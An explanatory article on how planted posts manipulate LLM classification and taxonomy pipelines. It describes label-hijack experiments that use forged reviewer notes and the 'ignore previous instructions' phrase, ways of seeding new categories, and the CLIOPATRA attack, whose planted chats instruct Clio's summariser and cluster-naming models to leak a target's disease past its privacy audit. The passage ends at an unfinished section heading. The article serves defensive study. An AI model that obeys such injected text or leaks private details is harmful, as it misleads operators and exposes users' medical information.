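# How planted posts can manipulate an LLM classification or taxonomy pipeline

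## What is an LLM classification pipeline, and where can an outsider's text enter it?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that predicts what comes next in a text. Organisations use LLMs to sort complaints by subject, social media posts by theme, and chat logs by the kind of help the user wanted. The pipeline is the series of steps that turns incoming posts into labels, counts and categories. The taxonomy is the set of categories, each with a name and definition, used to sort the posts. Some operators write the taxonomy themselves, while others let a model read the posts and propose one.

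*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that started with 5.7 million Reddit posts. One of Google's Gemini models picked out about 575,000 that described harm from AI, condensed them into short concepts, arranged the concepts into 12 categories with 47 subcategories, and assigned the posts to them. The collection was too large for anyone to read in full, and two researchers checked the final labels on 60 posts.

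Outsiders write everything in such a collection. A planted post is one that an attacker writes or places to change the pipeline's output. How much it can change the output depends on which steps read it and what those steps keep.

### How a model labels a post

In the simplest pipeline, the operator writes a template with instructions, a list of labels and a gap for the post. Software inserts the post and sends the model one continuous text, called the prompt. The model breaks this text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes how probable each possible next token is. Usually the most probable continuation becomes the label.

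A closed label set is a fixed list of labels from which the model must choose. Brady and Islam (2025), in *Iterative Topic Taxonomy Induction with LLMs*, enforced theirs with constrained decoding, in which software prevents the model from generating anything that is not on the list. The model always returns a valid label, but the post can still push it toward the wrong one, because the post sits in the same text as the instructions and can shift the probabilities of the labels.

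For example, *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) uses a prompt to find topics in Reddit posts about relationships. Short headings in square brackets introduce the existing topics, the instructions and the post. These headings look like boundaries to a human reader, but the model receives them as tokens, like the rest of the prompt, and anyone who writes a post can type a similar heading.

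Even honest posts are often hard to classify. When van Nuenen had four models sort 11,565 posts into the same 70 categories, all four agreed on only 17.8% of them. The two researchers who checked labels for Rowe and colleagues agreed with each other on 71.7% of posts. Many posts therefore have no single label that is plainly right, so if manipulation moves a post into a plausible neighbouring category, the change will probably look like ordinary disagreement.

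### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

Prompt injection is text inside the material a model is processing that changes the model's answer by acting as an instruction or as a false statement about the task. A post might give the classifier a command, or it might only claim that a moderator has already settled the label or that a category has a new definition.

David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), an article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes prompt injection to the fact that a model only predicts the next token and so has no way of handling data separately from instructions. In SQL injection, an older attack, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's text so that the database never runs that text. A prompt has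 no such separation, and David C thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never have an equivalent fix.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types into the system's input box. Guidance from the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a chat user who orders the model to reveal its hidden rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the system but writes something that the system later picks up. David C describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. Planted posts are mostly indirect, because the people who write them never interact with the classifier. Chat logs are harder to categorize, because a user talks to one model and a different model may later read the whole conversation as data.

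Injected text can be invisible to people. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of software vulnerabilities, covers text that humans cannot perceive, as long as the model parses it. A reviewer reading a post on a screen may therefore miss text that the model read.

Some planted posts contain no injection. Suppose someone submits a hundred invented complaints about late deliveries, each worded like a normal complaint. The model labels every one correctly, and the count for late deliveries goes up. A defence that looks for stray instructions won't detect these posts, because they contain false claims about deliveries rather than about the model's task.

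### Building categories one post at a time

When a pipeline creates its own categories, a post can affect how other posts are labeled, too. One common design is sequential discovery, which van Nuenen used on the Reddit posts. Software shows the model a post and the list of topics found so far. The model either returns the name of an existing topic or proposes one new name, which should be general enough to fit other posts. The software adds any new name to the list and includes the updated list in the prompt for the next post.

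Six models did this independently and produced 930 raw labels in total. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then merged labels with similar meanings into 70 categories. Finally, four models reread the posts and assigned each post one to three topics from the merged list.

The list of topics makes this design sensitive to individual posts. When the model creates a topic name after reading one post, that name is included in the prompt when it reads others. The poster does not write the name directly, and the merging step may absorb it into a broader topic, but the post's text can still influence how other people's posts are labeled.

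### Grouping first and naming afterwards

The alternative is to group similar posts before any model names a category (cluster-then-name). The best documented example is Clio, which Anthropic built to study how people use its assistant, Claude. Anthropic renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026. *Clio* (2024) describes the stages. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a local copy of the system to extract users' medical details, and adds some information about how the system works.

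1. A small model reads each conversation and writes a short answer to a question such as what the user was asking for. It has instructions to leave out private details. The designers call the answer a facet.
2. An embedding model turns each facet into a list of numbers, in such a way that facets with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the lists into a chosen number of groups. It assigns each item to the nearest cluster centre, which is the average position of a group, then recalculates the centres and repeats.
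4. Software discards clusters with too few accounts or too few conversations. Annamalai and colleagues give 50 conversations as an example of a minimum.
5. A larger model reads a random sample of facets from each remaining cluster, and some from other clusters for contrast, and writes a title and a two-sentence summary.
6. Another model grades each summary for privacy from 1 to 5, and the system drops those that reveal too much. This audit looks for personal information, and manipulation is outside its remit.
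7. Further rounds of clustering and prompting arrange the clusters under broader headings.

According to *Clio* (2024), Anthropic's announcement accompanying the paper, Claude does this work without human analysts. On 19,476 generated conversations with known topics, the system put 94% into the right high-level category, compared with 5% for random guessing. That is a good result for ordinary text, but it doesn't show how well the system handles text written to mislead it.

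Grouping makes it harder for a single post to create a category, because the pipeline discards clusters below the minimum size. This protection depends on whether the operator enforces that minimum. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it drops the minimum sizes and the privacy audit so that its staff can find and act against individual accounts.

Operators can also combine the two designs. Brady and Islam clustered political advertisements, then showed a model one cluster at a time, along with the topics so far, and asked whether an existing topic was adequate. At this stage the model read only the five most typical advertisements in each of the 73 clusters, or 365 of the 4,510 advertisements. Each of those 365 helped determine the topic of a whole cluster, which contained about 62 advertisements on average.

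### Taxonomies that keep changing

*EvoTaxo* (Li, Ma and Ye, 2026) describes a system for streams of posts whose subjects shift over time. A model reads each post alongside the current taxonomy and picks one of five actions: file the post under an existing category, skip it, add a category, add a short branch of categories, or revise what the taxonomy records about an existing category. Filing and skipping take effect at once. The other three actions are proposals that wait in a backlog until the end of a time window, which lasted a month, a quarter or a year in the experiments. Software then groups similar proposals, a model reviews each group along with some of the posts behind it, and a second review resolves conflicts.

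The delay is meant to stop isolated posts from reshaping the taxonomy. But the software groups the proposals twice, once by meaning and once by both meaning and date, because a real event can produce a short burst of posts that deserves its own category. A coordinated batch of planted posts would produce a similar burst. This is an inference from the design, because Li and colleagues tested only how well the taxonomy followed genuine discussion.

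A pipeline's carried-over state is whatever one run saves for the next. In EvoTaxo, this includes each category's definition, cues for what does and does not belong in it, and the proposals still in the backlog. The table shows where text from posts, or text derived from them, reaches a model in each design, and what each step saves.

| Design and step | What a model reads | What the step saves |
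|---|---|---|
| Sequential discovery (van Nuenen): finding topics | Full post, topics so far | New topic names, which enter later prompts |
| Merging | Raw topic names | The merged taxonomy |
| Labelling | Full post, merged taxonomy | Labels and counts |
| Cluster-then-name (*Clio*): summarising | Full conversation | A short facet |
| Clustering | Facet (embedding model only) | Group membership, cluster centres |
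| Naming | Sample of facets | Titles and summaries |
| Privacy audit | Titles and summaries | The clusters that pass |
| Arranging | Cluster names and descriptions | Broader categories |
| Revising (Li and colleagues): reading a post | Full post, taxonomy, definitions and cues | A label, or a proposal in the backlog |
| Reviewing proposals | Sample posts, proposals, taxonomy | Refined edits; deferred proposals stay in the backlog |
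| Resolving conflicts | Refined edits | Changed categories, definitions and cues |

Some items in the right-hand column may be discarded after the run. A one-off study can delete its cluster centres and topic names once the results are out. An operator who wants to compare this week's counts with last week's has a reason to keep those centres and names, and any effect a planted post had on them then remains as well.

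Large pipelines have more entry points than the table shows. In the study by Rowe and colleagues, the model read the full text of a post up to three times, first to decide whether it described an AI harm, then to code and summarise it, and finally to assign its final categories. Before that last step, the model also read concepts drawn from the summaries and merged them in batches of 200, so wording derived from one post shared a prompt with wording derived from many others. The first filter was deliberately permissive. In a check of 100 posts, it passed 97% of the relevant ones, and about three in ten of the posts it passed were irrelevant.

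### What the attacker can do, see and want

The attacker can write posts and can usually open several accounts, but cannot edit the operator's prompts or code, or the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. Corrupting the data from which a model learns its weights is a different attack, called training-time poisoning. It is realistic to assume that an attacker can post in volume, since Anthropic used Clio to find networks of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, which it then removed.

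Attackers differ more in what they can see. Some get no feedback and have to guess whether a post worked. Others see published results. Anthropic (2026) opened its tool to external researchers, who received category names and percentages, and has since released the aggregate data to the public. The best-informed attackers see the result for each post. *JevBreak* (2026) studies an attacker who also gets the model's probability for every label and can therefore tell whether each edit helped. Its 16 tasks include deciding which of seven teams should handle a customer's complaint and which of eight subjects the complaint is about. In both, the customer writes the text that the model reads. Even without the probabilities, the customer may learn which team the model chose by seeing which one replies.

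An attacker may want to control the label of a single post, as when a customer wants a complaint to reach a faster team. In a label hijack, text added to a post changes its label to the one the attacker chose. The attacker may instead want to change a category's count, for example to make a product fault look more common than it is. This takes many posts, but they may look ordinary and contain no injection. Lowering a count is harder, because a planted post that affects only its own label cannot remove genuine posts from a category.

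The remaining target is the category scheme itself, meaning which categories exist, what they are called and where their boundaries lie. If two categories merge or a definition narrows, genuine posts change category even though their text hasn't changed. Operators may struggle to notice. Anthropic reports that badly worded questions could make its own tool put conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. Those were honest mistakes by researchers, but deliberate distortion would be hard to catch for the same reason.

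### A running example

An operator might receive 10,000 genuine posts a week and sort them into 20 categories of about 500 each. If an attacker adds 100 planted posts, they make up about 1% of the week's stream, and a reviewer who reads 100 posts drawn at random from all 10,100 will see about one planted post on average.

If all 100 planted posts land in one category, it grows from 500 posts to 600. A chart of weekly counts shows a 20% rise, and the category's share of the stream goes from 5% to 5.9%. Each of the other 19 categories falls from 5% to 4.95%. If a model then names or redefines the enlarged category from a random sample of its posts, about one in six of the posts it reads will be planted. If only half of the planted posts land in the category, its count rises by 10%.

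Real categories are seldom this even in size. In Rowe and colleagues' taxonomy, 45% of posts were labeled as user frustration, while the next largest category had 16%. If there are 10,000 posts a week, 100 planted ones would enlarge a category that holds 45% of the posts by about 2%, but would triple a category of 50 posts.

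## Can the author of a post choose the label it receives?

A post's author can often choose its label, but the success rate depends heavily on the model and on what the attacker is allowed to add. In experiments published between September and November 2026, added text produced the attacker's chosen wrong label in anywhere from under 2% to nearly 100% of attempts.

Most of these experiments tested typed decision models. Such a model takes a text, a question and a fixed set of labels, and returns one label along with a probability for every label. *One Word Opens the Gate* (2026), a paper about attacks on these models, credits the format to Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe. OpenAI has a similar product, the Decisions API, which serves a model called gpt-6-luna. A typed decision model does the same job as the labelling step of a pipeline, so the results apply fairly directly to that step,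 but much less to steps that summarise posts or invent categories.

### Searching for text that works

*JevBreak*, the broadest test, was written by four employees of Enkrypt AI, a security vendor that is part of Anaconda. Enkrypt AI stands to gain if customers worry about such attacks, but the paper uses a public benchmark, which makes its figures easier to check.

The experiment used 240 records from the 16 tasks, which include sorting complaints, identifying the type of a contract clause, and judging whether a password found in code is real. Each wrong label for each record was a separate target, which gave 990 pairs of record and target. Every attack added text to the end of the one field an outsider would write and left the question, the labels and the rest of the record unchanged. The main measure is the targeted success rate, the share of attacks that produce the attacker's chosen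 wrong label on items the model had labelled correctly.

The first attacks used nine short fixed texts, each sent once and tailored only by filling in the task and the desired label. Some gave the model a command, some added a forged review note, and some imitated the classifier's output. Averaged over the nine, these texts succeeded in 6.3% to 33.1% of attacks, depending on the model. Six of the nine were disguised, either by encoding the text or by putting an invisible character between the letters. Disguise made the attacks weaker on nearly every model, so the average understates how often plain wording succeeds. The encoded versions succeeded in at most 8.8% of attacks.

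The team then searched for a text to suit each record and target. A language model wrote several versions of four components:

- a marker that makes the added text look like a separate part of the document
- a claim that someone with authority wrote it
- a statement that the desired label is correct
- a command to return that label

Software tried combinations of these and used the returned probabilities to see which ones moved the model closer to the target. It also removed components that made no difference. An attack could use up to 256 queries and counted as a success only if it worked again on a fresh call.

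| Model | Correct before attack | Fixed texts succeed | Searched texts succeed | Full control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 99.2% | 6.3% | 31.6% | 20.2% |
| Jev 1.13 | 98.3% | 7.5% | 36.6% | 21.9% |
| strands-2B | 90.4% | 8.8% | 57.3% | 39.6% |
| clef | 95.4% | 16.1% | 69.1% | 37.6% |
| decider-4b | 90.8% | 9.9% | 78.9% | 58.5% |
| gpt-6-luna | 95.0% | 20.9% | 88.2% | 77.2% |
| GLiNER2.5 | 65.0% | 33.1% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

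The median successful attack took between 17 and 72 queries, depending on the model, and a success cost between 0.2 and 2 US cents. A model's accuracy on ordinary records is a poor guide to its resistance to these attacks. Cloudflare's clef and OpenAI's gpt-6-luna were about equally accurate, yet attack texts found by search succeeded about 19 percentage points more often on gpt-6-luna. Upgrading from Jev 1.13 to Jev 1.14 stopped 107 attacks that had worked before, but allowed 57 that had failed.

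An attacker who can move a record to one wrong label may not be able to move it to another. The last column of the table therefore gives the share of correctly labelled records over which an attacker has full control, meaning that separate attacks on the same record can produce every wrong label. For a complaint with eight possible subjects, full control takes seven successful attacks, one for each wrong subject. The share ranged from 20.2% on Jev 1.14 to 98.1% on GLiNER2.5.

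These rates mix easy and hard cases, because a record with only two possible labels needs just one success for full control. On records with five or more wrong labels, the attackers had full control of 2 of 105 on Jev 1.14 and 1 of 105 on Jev 1.13, but 66 of 103 on gpt-6-luna and all 93 on GLiNER2.5. These figures are probably the better guide for a taxonomy of 20 categories, though no task had more than nine labels and nobody has run this kind of test on a list of 20.

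### Why a false claim often works better than a command

In the fixed-text attacks in *JevBreak*, a bare command to choose the target label succeeded 1.2% of the time on gpt-6-luna. A text with a similar command and a forged note that a reviewer had already approved the label succeeded 68.2% of the time. On Jev 1.13, the forged note raised the success rate by 16.7 percentage points. Around half of the successful searched texts on gpt-6-luna and both versions of Jev contained no command, which also suggests that attacks don't depend mainly on commands.

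Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranked but Not Stopped*, also found that planted text can steer a news article to a chosen label. They asked models to sort 200 articles into four topics, picked a wrong topic at random for each article, and added a short note claiming that editors had already filed it there. Three models accessed through providers' online services assigned the chosen wrong topic to 21% to 60% of articles. Adding a sentence that said only that the label was certain raised this to between 79% and 90%. A longer sentence that also asked for full probability on the chosen topic raised it to between 99% and 100%.

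In a separate run on other articles, the note alone hijacked 16% to 50% and the note with the longer sentence 95% to 99%. A command to ignore earlier instructions, combined with the same kind of certainty, managed only 2% to 14%. (These rates leave out articles that the model had already put in the target topic, but include some that it had put in another wrong one, so they differ slightly from targeted success rates.)

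Yao and colleagues wrote these sentences by hand, without querying any model. Two of the three models were general language models that answered with an option letter, much as in the simple pipeline where the operator pastes a post into a template. An attacker with no feedback can therefore do very well on some models, at least when there are only four topics.

*SoK* (2026), which classifies prompt injections by how they work, separates the instruction in an injected text from its apparent source and from the reason it gives for complying. An attacker can keep the same request and change who seems to be making it. *JevBreak* suggests that decision models are vulnerable to this because real records contain review notes and earlier decisions, which a model should take into account. Training a model to distrust commands in untrusted text does not teach it to distrust a claim about what somebody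 has already decided, which may be why such a claim does better than a command. *JevBreak* says that its data support this explanation but do not establish it.

An experiment on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, provides further support. In *Decision Hijacking*, Wu and Lim (2026) placed malicious requests in the material an agent reads and asked Jev to pick the agent's next action. The plain requests succeeded in 9 of 510 cases. None succeeded when they followed the familiar phrase about ignoring previous instructions.

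The pattern has exceptions. A single bare instruction is enough to hijack GLiNER2.5, a compact classifier with a different architecture from the other six models in the *JevBreak* test. On the two models that Yao and colleagues ran on their own machines, the longer certainty sentence raised the hijack rate much less, from 49% to 63% on one and from 86% to 91% on the other. On the first, a command also did better than the plain editorial note. Still, an operator who tests a classifier only with commands could badly underestimate its vulnerability. The bare command succeeded in about 1% to 2% of attacks on gpt-6-luna and both versions of Jev, so these models would look almost immune.

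### One model behind two interfaces

An operator can often reach the same model through more than one interface. The *JevBreak* team attacked gpt-6-luna through both the Decisions API and OpenAI's ordinary chat interface, using the same records and labels. In the chat version, they listed the options in the prompt and asked for a single letter. Both interfaces reported the same model name, which is the team's only evidence that the weights were the same.

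The Decisions API, which is built for choosing among fixed labels, was easier to manipulate than chat. Attacks using searched texts succeeded 88.2% of the time through the API and 76.5% through chat. The gap was wider for full control, at 77.2% through the API and 45.2% through chat.

The reason for the gap is unclear. The Decisions API may add a hidden prompt and extra training. It also shows the model the option names, which the attack texts used but the chat version left out. And it returns probabilities directly, whereas in chat the team had to estimate them by asking nine times and counting the answers. Those estimates give the attacker a cruder signal, so part of the gap may come from a worse search rather than a model that is harder to manipulate. Texts tuned for the Decisions API worked in only 28.0% of cases when the team replayed them in chat.

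The chat interface also lets the operator turn on reasoning, which makes the model write out intermediate steps before it answers. The attack's success rate fell to 61.3% with low reasoning and 59.9% with high reasoning, so it still worked more than half the time. Full control fell to 36.0% and 33.1%, respectively. Most of the reduction in both measures came from the low setting.

Reasoning helped mainly against commands. The share of successful texts in chat that contained a command fell from 32% without reasoning to 17% with it. But a fixed text that imitated the classifier's own earlier output became more effective with reasoning, rising from 36.1% to 44.8%. This fits the explanation above, because a model can decide not to follow an order in a post but can't use the prompt to check a post's claim that a moderator has already ruled on it.

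### Why other experiments report such different rates

When Wu and Lim also let their attacker rewrite its text up to 24 times, using Jev's probabilities as feedback, its success rate rose from 1.8% to 3.5%, or from 9 cases to 18. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) had much more success in *JevOut*, redirecting between 61.4% and 73.2% of correct decisions on four models. They added background that seemed to belong with the original text, such as a sentence about a related issue in a question on climate ethics. The additions contained no commands and did not name an answer.

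All three teams tested version 1.13 of Jev, so the model itself cannot explain the spread.

| | Wu and Lim | *JevBreak* | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | An agent's next action, from three options | 16 tasks with two to nine labels | Seven datasets of knowledge, reasoning and tool choice |
| Permitted text | A set malicious request with minor variations | Any claim or command, at the end of one field | Natural-sounding background, anywhere in the text |
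| Wrong answer sought | One fixed by the benchmark | Every wrong label in turn | The likeliest wrong option |
| Query limit | 24 after the first attempt | 256 | 64 |
| Success on Jev 1.13 | 3.5% | 36.6% | 61.4% |

The choice of target probably explains much of the difference. Xu and colleagues always aimed for the wrong option that the model already rated most likely. *JevBreak* had to reach every wrong label, including absurd ones. Wu and Lim paired each of 30 malicious goals with each of 17 user contexts, so the action they wanted often had little to do with the user's request. Even on similar decisions, where Jev had to choose a software tool, Xu and colleagues succeeded in 85.7% of cases, against 3.5% for Wu and Lim.

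Attacks on Jev also succeeded more often when the right label started with a smaller lead in probability. *JevBreak* sorted Jev's records by the size of that lead, and the success rate fell from 62% in the group with the smallest leads to 21% in the group with the largest. On gpt-6-luna, the rate stayed between 84% and 92% across all groups, so a clear-cut post is safer only on some models. In Wu and Lim's experiment, the attack succeeded in all 13 cases where the options started nearly tied or the attacker's option already led. All 13 involved the same malicious goal, dispatching the emergency services, so it is risky to generalise from them.

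The share of the text that the attacker writes also seems to matter. In the remaining cases, where Jev clearly favored the right action, Wu and Lim succeeded in 1 of 468 when the malicious request was inside a longer document and in 4 of 29 when it made up most of the tool output. They noticed this pattern after the fact and present it as exploratory. If it holds, their low overall success rate is a poor guide to a pipeline that sorts posts, because the attacker writes the entire post.

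Most of the gain from repeated queries comes early. Wu and Lim's attacks stopped improving after about 12 queries, and Xu and colleagues found most of their successes within the first 16. On Jev, one sentence written with the target in mind succeeded 16.9% of the time. Making up to 64 independent attempts raised this to 48.0%, and building on the most promising attempts, with the same limit, raised it to 61.4%. An attacker can also prepare a text on a different model. When Xu and colleagues tested texts made for one model on another with different weights, 21.1% to 31.2% produced the same wrong answer without further changes.

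The choice of labels also affects how often an attack succeeds. Yao and colleagues tested an easy task, sorting encyclopedia entries into companies, athletes, animals and films, and a harder one, sorting questions into four topics that people easily confuse, such as health and family. They counted 36 hijacks on the model Kimi-K3 in the easy task and 337 in the harder one, out of at most 1,800 attempts each. The comparison is loose because they used different added texts for the two tasks, but taxonomies of posts look more like the harder task, since their categories often overlap.

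The tests that most resemble a pipeline for posts give mixed results. In *JevBreak*, texts found by search succeeded in only 3% to 9% of attacks on Jev when the task was to sort complaints by team or by subject, while handwritten notes hijacked the classification of nearly every news article on three other models. The complaints still contained the customer's original account, which contradicted whatever the attacker added. When the task was to guess from a bug report which file a programmer had changed, attacks succeeded 83% to 100% of the time across all models, and naming a plausible file contradicted nothing in the report. Someone who writes a post from scratch can leave out whatever would contradict the desired label, which should make the attack easier than it was on the complaints, although none of these experiments tested that.

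### What a closed label set guarantees

A closed label set provides some protection. If a step can output only one of 20 labels, a planted post cannot make it write a paragraph that a later step treats as instructions. A label hijack at that step can cause only a wrong label and whatever follows from it. Steps that write summaries or category names don't have this protection.

But the restriction applies only to the form of the answer. According to TypeSafe's documentation, as quoted in *JevBreak*, every output is "constrained to the supplied options". This remains true during a successful attack, because the attacker wants one of those options. A check that the answer is on the list will therefore pass every hijacked label. Unless the operator adds a label for posts that appear to address the classifier, the model has to put such a post in one of the ordinary categories.

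The model also reads the list of options. *One Word Opens the Gate* points out that the operator supplies a short name and a written definition for each option. The definition always goes into the model, and the name may too, depending on the software. A category's wording can therefore influence the result, and a post can exploit this. In some of the searched attacks in *JevBreak*, the added text copied the desired label's definition into the record. An attacker who has seen the operator's published category descriptions could do the same.

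An operator's confidence gate, a rule that sends doubtful cases to a person, would use the same probabilities that guide an attacker's search.

### Where injection ends and misleading content begins

The forged review notes are clearly prompt injection, because they contain a false statement about the classification task. It is less clear whether the background sentences that Xu and colleagues used are prompt injection, because if added text changes what a case is about, the changed label may be correct.

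Xu and colleagues required each addition to leave the right answer unchanged. They had three people judge 250 of the successful additions without knowing which wrong answer the attack targeted. By majority vote, 91.6% read naturally, left the right answer unchanged and contained no decisive evidence for another.

Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026) found this test inadequate in *Same Facts, Different Decision*. They ran the same attack on Jev with its published code and got 125 successes. A separate model found new facts about the case in 99 of them. Two people checked a random 30 and agreed on a new fact in 17.

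Xu and colleagues allowed a new fact as long as it didn't change the right answer, while Wang and colleagues ruled out new facts altogether. A new fact does not prove that the new label was justified, because a complaint can gain a true detail about the weather and still be about something else. Some of the 61% to 73% probably does come from models responding reasonably to new information, but the human check by Xu and colleagues suggests that this part is small.

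Wang and colleagues then looked for cases that left no room for such doubt. They gave each model a record with up to ten comments clearly marked as external. One model wrote comments in favor of a wrong answer, and another rejected any comment that added a fact, gave a command, claimed authority or altered the question. In one example, two comments presented a sarcastic jibe in a review as praise, and Jev's rating moved from negative to neutral.

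Comments of this kind overturned 75 of 216 correct decisions (34.7%) on Jev. A later check by another model upheld 65 of the 75. The rate on five other models was 47% to 67%. Any wrong answer counted as a success, so these rates are not comparable with those of targeted attacks.

The most effective comments reinterpreted the question's criterion, an approach used in 62% of the successes that needed only one comment. The attacks also succeeded much more often on questions about long stories that called for an overall judgement (59.7% after the later check) than on yes-or-no questions (17.6%). Many categories for posts are similarly open to interpretation. A complaint that a parcel came late and the seller ignored three emails could go under delivery or customer service, and a sentence arguing that the silence was the real problem might determine which label it receives. That sentence contains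 no command or false statement, and may be the customer's honest opinion.

Wang and colleagues consider a changed decision legitimate only if someone with authority over the facts has changed them; otherwise, they consider it manipulation. This rule works when one person writes the record and others comment on it. It helps little with a post, because the same outsider supplies the facts, the interpretation and any attempt at manipulation, and the operator has no earlier version to compare with it.

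Suppose a customer whose parcel came late wants the complaint to go to the fraud team, which replies faster. The customer could add a forged note that an agent has already assigned the complaint to that team. This is prompt injection, which someone reading the whole post would probably notice. The customer could instead argue that taking money for a late parcel is fraud, which is an opinion about what the category covers. Or the customer could invent an unauthorised card payment. The fraud label would then be correct for the complaint as written, and only the payment records would show that the complaint is false.

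An attacker who only wants to inflate a count can post invented complaints. Prompt injection is useful mainly when a post has to keep its real subject but receive a different label, as when an advertisement needs to be labeled as ordinary conversation.

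## Can planted posts create, merge or rename categories?

If a pipeline writes its own list of categories, planted posts can probably add categories and influence their names. The evidence is thinner than for label hijacks, which leave the list unchanged, because no published experiment seems to have used planted posts to falsify a taxonomy. The closest is a privacy attack on a copy of Clio, in which planted chats controlled the wording of category summaries. For the other designs, the published procedures give a rough idea of how many posts an attacker would need, from one to perhaps thousands.

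### Getting a new topic past the merging step

In sequential discovery, the model can propose a new category from a single post, so an attacker can get a topic onto the list by writing about something the list doesn't cover. An injection might also dictate the topic's name, because the model returns the name as free text and any wording is valid. The experiments on label hijacks all used fixed sets of answers, so they don't show how often dictating a name would work.

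The new topic then has to survive merging, which in van Nuenen's study left one category for about every 13 raw names. The described procedure includes no minimum number of posts, so it doesn't remove topics for being rare. A planted topic is more likely to disappear because it resembles another one. A topic about late parcels would probably be merged into a broader delivery category, while a topic that nobody else mentions has a better chance of staying separate.

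An attacker may also be able to use merging to join two genuine categories. For example, if planted posts led the model to add a topic called "delivery and refund problems", the merging model might combine it with the separate topics for delivery and refunds. This is a guess based on the design, and a merging prompt that asked for narrow categories might prevent it.

### Ten proposals and two reviews

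EvoTaxo, the system for streams of posts, requires more support before it changes anything, and Li and colleagues set the minimum at ten similar proposals. The software first sorts proposals by the kind of change and the category affected, so an attacker needs at least ten posts that lead the model to suggest much the same change for the same category. One of their datasets had 18,394 posts about US immigration enforcement over roughly 13 months, so ten posts would be about 0.7% of an average month's total.

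The ten don't have to arrive in the same month, because unused proposals stay in the backlog. But posting them together helps. When the software groups proposals by both meaning and date, it calculates the distance between two proposals as

distance = ½ × difference in meaning + ½ × gap in time,

where the gap in time runs from 0 for simultaneous posts to 1 for posts at opposite ends of the period. Two proposals with a difference in meaning of 0.4 are 0.2 apart if they arrive together and 0.7 apart if they arrive at opposite ends. A coordinated batch can therefore vary its wording more than scattered posts can and still count as one group.

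Ten proposals are only enough to create a candidate, which two model reviews can still reject or rewrite. When Li and colleagues removed the second review in a test on posts about opiates, the taxonomy grew from 25 nodes (topics and subtopics) to 70. However, that review looks for changes that overlap or conflict, and a planted category on a new subject may do neither. The first reviewer also reads some of the posts behind each candidate, so an injection in a planted post could reach it directly. Li and colleagues did not test the system against an attacker.

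EvoTaxo has no action for merging or renaming categories. It can revise a category's definition and the cues for what belongs in it, so planted posts might widen or narrow a category without changing its name. Someone who follows the weekly counts could easily miss this.

### Getting onto the list that the naming model reads

Rowe and colleagues ran a pipeline on 575,000 posts about AI harms. It merged 1.6 million short concepts, such as "API token leaks", into about 43,000. Software then ranked the merged concepts by how many posts each came from and passed the top 20,000 to the model in a single prompt, with instructions to produce a two-level taxonomy.

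The cutoff was a rank, and the procedure as described includes no minimum number of posts. On average, each merged concept combined about 37 raw ones. Such counts usually include a few huge entries and many tiny ones, so the concept in 20,000th place probably had fewer than 37 posts. If so, a few dozen posts making the same invented complaint would be enough to reach the naming prompt, despite being less than 0.01% of the collection.

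Planted posts can reach the prompt much more easily than they can create a category. The model turned 20,000 concepts into 47 subcategories, or more than 400 concepts each on average. Rowe and colleagues found that some themes from an expert taxonomy appeared in the posts but had no subcategory of their own, which they attribute to the themes making up too small a share of the data. The subcategory for grief over discontinued AI companions holds about 8,500 posts, or 1.5% of the total. There may be smaller subcategories, but this one suggests that an attacker who relied on volume might need thousands of posts.

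A prompt injection might need fewer planted posts if it could tell the model how to arrange the taxonomy. The instruction would have to survive two rounds of shortening, because the posts are summarized and the summaries are then reduced to concepts of a few words before the naming model reads them. The attack on Clio shows that an instruction can survive one such round.

### How the attack on Clio worked

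Annamalai and colleagues designed an attack called CLIOPATRA to learn a stranger's disease from Clio's cluster summaries, and ran it on a local copy of the system. The attacker knew the stranger's age, gender and one symptom, as well as which models the system used, and had a list of possible diseases.

Each run mixed one target chat with 1,000 chats from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between users and OpenAI's GPT models. In each target chat, an invented person described a medical problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the 100 target chats from artificial patient records. The number of clusters was set to average 50 chats per cluster, which was also Clio's minimum cluster size.

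The attacker added 49 copies of a planted chat, which had four parts:

- a request about a patient with the target's age, gender and symptom, so that the planted chats would land in the same cluster as the target
- an instruction to the model that names clusters, telling it to include the private details
- an outer instruction to the model that summarises each chat, telling it to leave the rest of the text unchanged
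- a request for a trivial reply from the assistant, so that the reply would add nothing to the summary

The number of planted chats was set at 49 because the system discarded clusters of fewer than 50. A cluster of only the planted chats was therefore discarded, but if the target joined them, the cluster reached 50 and its summary appeared in the results.

The attacker then searched the summaries for the known details and the name of a disease, and guessed when this failed. Guessing from the known details alone was right for 22% of targets. The table shows results for four model families: Qwen (Alibaba), Gemma (Google), LLaMA (Meta) and Claude.

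| Share of targets | Qwen | Gemma | LLaMA | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted chats joined the target's cluster | 89% | 46% | 52% | 43% |
| Correct disease, from a word search plus guesses | 71% | 37% | 37% | 34% |
| Correct disease, when a model read the summaries | 81% | 44% | 42% | 39% |
| Word search gave an answer without guessing | 65% | 19% | 20% | 17% |

The last row is the most useful because it leaves out lucky guesses. The answers in that row were correct 98.4% of the time on Qwen and every time on the other three models. On Claude, the model Clio's designers wrote the prompts for, the attack therefore produced a usable summary for about one target in six.

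The attack succeeded less often as the collection grew. In a separate experiment, the attacker knew five symptoms and gave an answer only when a summary supplied one. With Claude models, summaries supplied an answer for 26% of targets among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The number of clusters grew from about 20 to about 2,000, so each covered a narrower subject and the planted chats more often landed outside the target's cluster.

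Annamalai and colleagues tested Clio's automated privacy audit on 163 clusters that had revealed a disease. It flagged none of them as a violation and gave more than half of them the best possible score. Replacing the auditor with Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't help. The auditors' stated reason for the high scores was that the summaries contained no names or locations.

### Does this work for false categories?

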